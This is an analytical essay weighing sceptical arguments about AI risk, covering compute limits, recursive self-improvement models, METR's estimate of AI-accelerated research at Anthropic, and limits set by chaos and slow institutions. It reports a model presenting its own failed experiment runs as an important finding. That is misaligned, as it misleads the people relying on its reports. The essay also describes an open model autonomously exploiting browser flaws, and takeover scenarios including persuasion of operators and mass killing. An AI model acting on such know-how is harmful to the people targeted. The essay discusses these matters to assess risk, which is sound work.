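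This weakens the bet on a chip shortage but doesn't refute it, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. They have to test each idea by training models, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A severe shortage would therefore slow progress from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. AI's growing part in that research could counteract the slowdown.

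If the largest training run in 2030 falls far short of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, that will support the sceptics only if developers wanted a larger run and couldn't get one. The models' capabilities are better evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can still compare models after the easier tests have become useless. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's score. The record was above the earlier trend, although Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is only one data point.

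The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that resources will become scarce in 2028 and 2029, so those years would be a fair test. The bet on scarce resources will have been right, at least for that period, if the best score rises by less than seven points in each year, and wrong if it keeps rising by about 14 points a year while growth in computing power slows.

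### Marcus and the wall

The best-known bet against present methods is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, as all of today's language models do. Marcus began with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the technique. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would clearly be better within five years, but by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

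Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that "might not hold forever", and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands anything. He thought deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. His essay is more cautious than its title and sets no date, but he names specific failures that readers can check.

One was everyday reasoning, which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had tested by giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Today's models easily get this right, but the example has been in print so long that it is no longer a good test.

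Arithmetic was another, and deep learning has since gone far beyond what Marcus was asking for. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Others underestimated this progress too. Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that forecasters with excellent records in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI reached that standard in July 2025.

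Marcus also emphasised the results of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon. A program built entirely from hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected this was because the game creates a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot simply memorise it. Slay the Spire, a strategy game, also changes with each attempt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of their games. This was a different game, played at the basic difficulty, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks cannot cope with novelty.

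Marcus's complaint about truthfulness has held up better. He cited research in which larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy, and some of the strongest models of 2026 still often guess when they lack the answer. Two years after the essay, he wrote in *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns".

On scaling laws, Marcus was right that predicting words is different from being capable. But he expected prediction to improve while real ability lagged behind, and between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 ability improved more than prediction did. He can fairly say that scaling up pretraining alone stalled for a while at OpenAI, but developers got around this by training the models in other ways.

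#### Did developers add the missing ingredient?

Marcus wanted to keep neural networks and combine them with *symbol manipulation*, in which a program applies exact rules to symbols, as a calculator does with numbers or a word processor with text. Such rules work equally well on cases that look nothing like earlier examples. He also pointed out that they make formal verification easier. He counted AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves, as this kind of hybrid.

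By that standard, a language model that runs code or writes proofs for Lean to check is also a hybrid. Koplow and colleagues' comparison of models with and without tools is strong evidence that Marcus was right about the value of exact rules. He seems to have been wrong about how much work it would take to add them. The network had already learned to program from text, so developers could give it access to an ordinary computer instead of redesigning it around symbols.

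Language models also gained some of this ability without such tools, and can now do a good deal of symbolic reasoning in their chains of thought. Marcus can therefore claim part of the credit, but this shouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI, because a hybrid system can be just as dangerous as a pure neural network.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people's abilities in every area. That prediction is still unsettled. It would prove right if, by about 2030, general-purpose models with ordinary tools still couldn't do open-ended work reliably, but systems with symbolic reasoning built into their design could. It would prove wrong if the general-purpose models could do such work reliably first.

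### Where AI still falls short

Epoch AI has tested models on open-ended work of this kind. Its researchers took 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded six models by the standards they apply to human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work, because a human employee who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it or start again.

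Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, but designed a crowded chart that was hard to read. The models generally did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement. One would expect this if much of their recent progress comes from practising on tasks that a program can check.

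Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So a model's index score is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job.

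This is the best current evidence for the sceptics, but the test is harder than it looks. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, models will always fail most of those that remain. The trend also counts against the sceptics. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, well enough for a paying client. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is about a sixfold increase, though the model still fails about five projects out of six.

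A model can also be dangerous without being a good employee. In another Epoch AI experiment, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached users and worked out how to attack the faults they repaired. It could not do the same to Google's Chrome. Breaking into a browser has a clear test of success, and AI is improving fastest at tasks of that kind.

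Robots have advanced more slowly than language models. Marcus used Rosey, the cartoon housekeeper who understands all kinds of requests and carries them out safely, as an example of what AI was nowhere near achieving. When Tesla announced its humanoid robot Optimus in 2021, it showed a person in a costume. Engineers have built real humanoid robots since then, but none that can take over an unfamiliar household as Rosey could.

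There are good reasons for the delay in robotics. The internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a shirt or open a jar. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in an hour, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and breaks things when it fails. Simulations help, but they get details such as friction and soft materials wrong. Even a robot that worked perfectly would need factories and a supply of parts.

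A sceptic could turn this into a clear bet, for instance that no robot on sale by the end of 2030 will be able to clean and tidy an unfamiliar home without human help. That bet has a better chance than most of the others here, but winning it would be little evidence that AI can't become dangerous, because most of the tasks on Carlsmith's list need only a computer.

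## The claim that self-improvement must fizzle out

People do AI research almost entirely on computers, and AI already does a growing share of it. Better AI could therefore help produce still better AI, a loop that researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. If each round came faster than the last, machines might go from matching the best humans to far surpassing them before anyone had time to react. Some sceptics think such a loop is impossible, while others accept that it could start but expect it to fizzle out.

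### Good's argument and its gap

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how this could happen:

1. Define an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

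Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if each machine does improve on the last, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep getting better forever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

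Chalmers tried to fill this gap by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he compared Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing's led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He is right, and one case can't show that the same thing would happen repeatedly. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who expects machines to far surpass people, treated the size of the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

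### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence always belongs to a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more. He also cited the no free lunch theorems as proof that no intelligence is general. A human brain is specialised for human life, and he doubted that one placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

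Yudkowsky responded point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorems have the same weakness here as in arguments about learning, since they treat every possible world as equally likely. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, as three ways of predicting coin flips show. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with a coin of that bias. Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. A person can also notice that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. None of these methods is perfectly general, but each works for more kinds of coin than the one before.

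Yudkowsky also pointed out that human intelligence depends on bodies, surroundings and culture, yet people still became far more capable than chimpanzees. Any argument that would have ruled this out must be wrong. His other example, AlphaGo Zero, is less convincing. This program taught itself Go in three days, without studying human games, and became much better than any person. But it could play as many games against itself as it needed, each with a clear winner, while AI research gives slower and less certain feedback.

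Chollet's essay also argues from experience that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep progress roughly linear, even though investors, armies and scientists all use their gains to make further gains. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly accepted the point about recent science and blamed bureaucracy for the slow progress. The argument from experience is the better part of Chollet's case, but it concerns how fast progress tends to be, so it can't justify the word "impossibility". Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to eventually build AI more intelligent than any one person. He denied only that such AI could then take off by itself, so his argument doesn't refute Carlsmith's first premise.

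### The missing recipe

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, argued in a 2026 video that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to perform to build something smarter than people. If anyone could, she argued, they would have built it already. She concluded that forecasts of such AI by 2030 are "completely baseless" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

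Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Nobody has complete instructions for any invention that doesn't exist yet, so by the same reasoning people should ignore all of them. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hattiangadi's reasoning would imply that the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis, because nobody had built one.

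Häggström's objection succeeds. The lack of a recipe is a good reason to be unsure about dates, but it describes what people know now, the kind of claim Rapaport called an Epistemic Cannot. It is also less of an obstacle in AI than in most engineering, because developers don't choose a model's operations. The operations that let OpenAI's model find the unit distance proof came out of training, and nobody wrote them down.

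The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a milder version of the claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is many key innovations away. He calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He does expect reckless experiments with AI agents to cause harm, but more "cyber mayhem" than catastrophe.

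The claim about missing innovations is a reasonable engineering bet, although Newport sets no date by which anyone could check it. It doesn't rebut the companies' main point that AI may find some of those innovations. The complaint about details is fair for Good's paragraph but less so for later work, which has tried to calculate how fast the loop would run.

### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

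Thorstad accepts that an intelligence explosion is physically possible. He argues that it requires very fast growth for a very long time, and that its defenders haven't given strong enough reasons to expect such growth. In Bostrom's model, for example, a system's intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry's research effort grew about 18-fold.

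Bottlenecks can also slow self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts, so intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware and software behind it.

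Fast growth often does stop. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, but it is actually a little over eight billion.

But Thorstad is arguing against a machine that exceeds people by orders of magnitude. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that only goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A system could satisfy Carlsmith's premise after a jump of that size, so self-improvement could slow down as Thorstad expects and still produce something dangerous.

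### The ratio that decides whether progress speeds up

A standard model from the economics of growth reduces much of this dispute to one number:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ.

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and R is the amount of research effort. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is low if researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. Extra people can add surprisingly little, as when Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum.

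While people do the research, R doesn't depend on A. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the software improves by a constant amount each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If AI does the research, R rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ),

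and each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The table uses a β of 1 and an assumed time of one year for the first doubling. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| λ | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last one | 5.8 years |
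| 1.0 | the same as the last one | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last one | 30 years |

At 1.2, the formula makes A infinite after 7.7 years, which only means that it must stop applying before then.

Since β already represents diminishing returns, a sceptic has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI's research effort grows, not just that they get harder to find. By Thorstad's figures for chips, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times over 43 years, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. For growth to stay steady in this model, β × 21.5 has to equal λ × 4.2, so λ/β was about 5. That is far above 1, even though chips are one of the best-known examples of diminishing returns. If chips had been able to do chip research, and if twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

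Thorstad could reasonably dispute the second "if", because chess ratings rise so slowly with computing power. If research effort grew only with the fifth root of A, even a ratio of 5 would only keep growth steady. The ratio for chips may also differ greatly from the ratio for AI software.

Published estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. According to Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, their model gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. Mukunda, a sceptic, notes that even this model has returns falling as software approaches its limits.

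A ratio below 1 also allows a burst of progress at the start. Suppose AI software has been doubling once a year, and automation suddenly makes research effort ten times as large. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, progress immediately becomes about five times as fast (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and then each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The first year still brings 3.7 doublings, which would have taken nearly four years at the old rate.

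### When experiments need chips

The supply of chips also limits how many ideas researchers can test. Suppose research effort, R, is the square root of A × C, where C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays fixed, doubling A raises R by only about 41%, so progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 2. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of A would take 1.32 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

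The limit is even tighter if thinking can't replace experiments at all. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which everything in AI research other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes up half of researchers' time and can't be sped up, even instantaneous coding only doubles their output.

Yudkowsky addressed this objection in his reply to Chollet. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who had ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner. Some substitution of thinking for compute does seem likely. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, although researchers can confirm some ideas only in very large models. The supply of chips is still growing, so assuming a fixed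 C is too pessimistic for the next few years.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

In early 2025 the evidence favoured the sceptics. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial covered only one setting and the models of the time, but it is a good reason not to trust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

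METR's latest study relies less on such impressions. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

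The estimate is rough. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

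Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on Thorstad's and Kwa's arguments. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

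Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't show that λ/β is above 1. Handing more of the research to AI raises R, which can speed up progress whatever the ratio is. The ratio becomes decisive only when AI does nearly all the research. The evidence does count against the claim that the loop can't start.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

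In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a figure above 2 plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

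In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. This announcement was partly a forecast, because Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

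### How far the forecasts disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028. His previous date was late 2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

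METR's report changed their minds much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

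Several simpler calculations support Lifland and colleagues' dates. If the recent pace continues without accelerating further, their extrapolation reaches such a researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, though METR's 2025 trial shows why such reports deserve caution. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. A revision this large, based on one report with most of its best evidence redacted, suggests their dates could move a long way again in either direction.

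Other forecasts vary widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. On Patel's podcast in 2025, well before METR's report, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI that could fully replace remote workers was still decades away, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs that extra research effort can't replace.

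*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop where experts had already split along these lines. Some expected automated research to bring rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks their best arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. Erdil's forecast is an example, since it puts full automation far off but doesn't rule it out.

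The bet that self-improvement will fizzle out should become testable once AI does nearly all the research at a leading company. The sceptics will have been right about the ratio if the company's models then take longer and longer to improve by the same amount, even though its supply of chips keeps growing as before, and wrong if the improvements keep coming faster without faster growth in chips.

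## Limits on what any intelligence can do in the world

Even if AI research speeds up and produces machines far more intelligent than people, they would still have to act in a world that is hard to predict and slow to change. Some sceptics therefore accept that AI will become very capable but deny that this would give it overwhelming power. Part of their case is mathematical, and the rest concerns how long it takes to test a drug, build a factory or change how an organisation works.

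### How far ahead anyone can see

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the state of every object at one instant, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why no real machine could do this. They consider a machine of unlimited intelligence that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit on what it can do also applies to weaker machines.

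The obstacle is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches δ · e^(λt) after a time t. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, and this happens at the time

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 a day. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. To see a year further ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. No instrument could be that precise, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty for every particle, and chaos can amplify even that to a visible size.

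Weather is the usual example. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records. The formula overestimates how much better measurements would extend a weather forecast, because it uses the same growth rate for errors of every size. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones.

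Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. Since 5¹² is about 244 million, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk after 12 bounces.

The limit that chaos places on prediction applies to every possible machine, and it is much firmer than any forecast about chips or data. It concerns what a finished machine could do, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument about non-ergodic systems concerns whether anyone can build one. But it rules out only predicting particular events in a chaotic system far in advance. Averages are often still predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Berlin on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages become unpredictable, because the pattern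 itself keeps changing.

People can also succeed in a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Good pinball players easily beat beginners. They catch the ball on a raised flipper, stop it and aim again, so they never have to foresee twelve bounces. A machine that can watch what happens and correct its course needs to predict only as far as its next chance to act. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter makes a similar point that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on predicting the unpredictable. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that these limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

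### Better hurricane forecasts

A proof that forecasts have a limit doesn't show that forecasters have reached it. Heninger and Johnson note that large simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead. AI has improved forecasts further. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths considerably better than the main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System.

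The formula helps explain why such gains are possible. If errors double every two days, better measurements that cut the starting error by 29% extend the forecast by a day. A better model can also extend it, since errors in the model spoil a forecast too. An extra day is therefore achievable, though an extra year is not, and it gives a coastal town another day to evacuate.

### Does chaos protect people from manipulation?

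Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to keep precise control of a particular person for long. Their evidence is incomplete, because single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave either chaotically or in an orderly way, and nobody knows which dominates in the whole brain.

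AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories such as one in which a confined AI says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they speak to, which sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to understand. Chaos is a good reason not to believe such stories, because other tiny disturbances would soon swamp the effect of the operator's tone.

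Ordinary persuasion doesn't need that kind of foresight. A fraudster who sends 100,000 emails can't predict who will reply, but if one person in a thousand does, there are 100 victims. An AI in a conversation can also adjust to each answer. So chaos doesn't remove persuasion from Carlsmith's list of dangerous abilities.

Chaos in the brain could make it much harder to build AI by simulating a human brain in detail. If single neurons amplify tiny disturbances, a simple model of a neuron won't be good enough, and the simulation might have to represent proteins or even atoms. Heninger and Johnson treat this as a reason to think human-level AI could be harder to build than people expect. That reason is weaker now that developers have made so much progress without simulating a brain.

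### The slow steps after an invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on time instead of mathematics. Their essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They divide the process into four stages:

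- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products.
- **Adoption:** people and organisations decide to use the products.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through the economy, as people learn new habits and organisations change their structures and rules.

Each stage can only go so fast. One limit comes from testing in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for a car to encounter rare situations before they can learn from its failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. Institutions can be even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

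Medicine has some of the longest delays. One example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. A 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, found encouraging signs that the drug improved lung function. But before approval, a drug like this normally also needs a Phase 3 trial, which follows more patients for longer and usually takes years. Even if an AI could design the next drug in an afternoon, that drug would need its own trials, and finding out whether it slows scarring over a year would still take a year.

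In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use such delays to answer the argument from recursive self-improvement. They write that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI research goes, because even a machine that became ten times as intelligent overnight wouldn't make a patient's lungs respond any sooner.

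But some of these external limits are firmer than others. A regulator can change the order in which it requires tests, but not the time a lung takes to heal. In 2020 British regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine within eleven months of scientists publishing the virus's genome, partly because developers ran stages in parallel that usually follow one another. Some delays disappear even more easily. The guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to switch to reasoning automatically, and use rose dramatically. The words "and should be" also show that part of the thesis is advice. If a limit depends on people keeping it in place, they can also give it up, for instance because a competitor already has.

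### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025. So far the economic evidence mostly supports them. In May 2026 they discussed the views of the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly. Economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

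They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they argue that good teams are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that nobody could remove with the available data. This resembles the limit that chaos sets, but no theorem proves it, so it is a bet. It would be wrong if an AI clearly beat such teams on a long series of the same questions.

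The prediction about persuasion matters more for assessing danger. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people become more capable as their tools improve, and that those tools include AI. This is reasonable, but it would make people facing a hostile AI safer only if their tools were about as good as the attacker's and they used them in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. That judgement looks much less secure now that METR has estimated that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

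### Pinker and Alexander on experiments

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more general argument in an exchange with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He objected that people who fear AI imagine superintelligence as "perfect omniscience". He wrote that any intelligent system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

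Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no convincing reason for that to happen just below human ability. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can't overtake people, but it doesn't address the point about experiments, because a machine could be far more intelligent than any chemist and still have to mix two substances to find out how they react.

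In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacked one of the endings of *AI 2027*. In that scenario an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels for about three months, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The need for experiments is a strong objection to the three-month timeline. Building that fast in places where nobody has built before would involve many failures, and each would take time to find and fix. But if the work took ten years, the scenario could end the same way unless people used those years to prevent it.

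Pinker's premise is true, but the delay it implies depends on the subject. A drug trial takes years, while a program can test a guess about software in seconds and run thousands of tests overnight.

### What would an AI need in order to do harm?

Chaos and slow institutions can make AI safe only if causing harm requires something that they prevent. The table applies this test to five things an AI might try to do.

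| Goal | Does it need long-range prediction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a society through tiny nudges | Yes | Chaos, which probably rules it out |
| Defraud large numbers of people | No | Suspicious victims, banks and police |
| Break into a computer network | No | Defenders who notice and respond |
| Develop a new medicine | No | Years of trials |
| Build its own factories and power stations | No | Construction, materials and permits |

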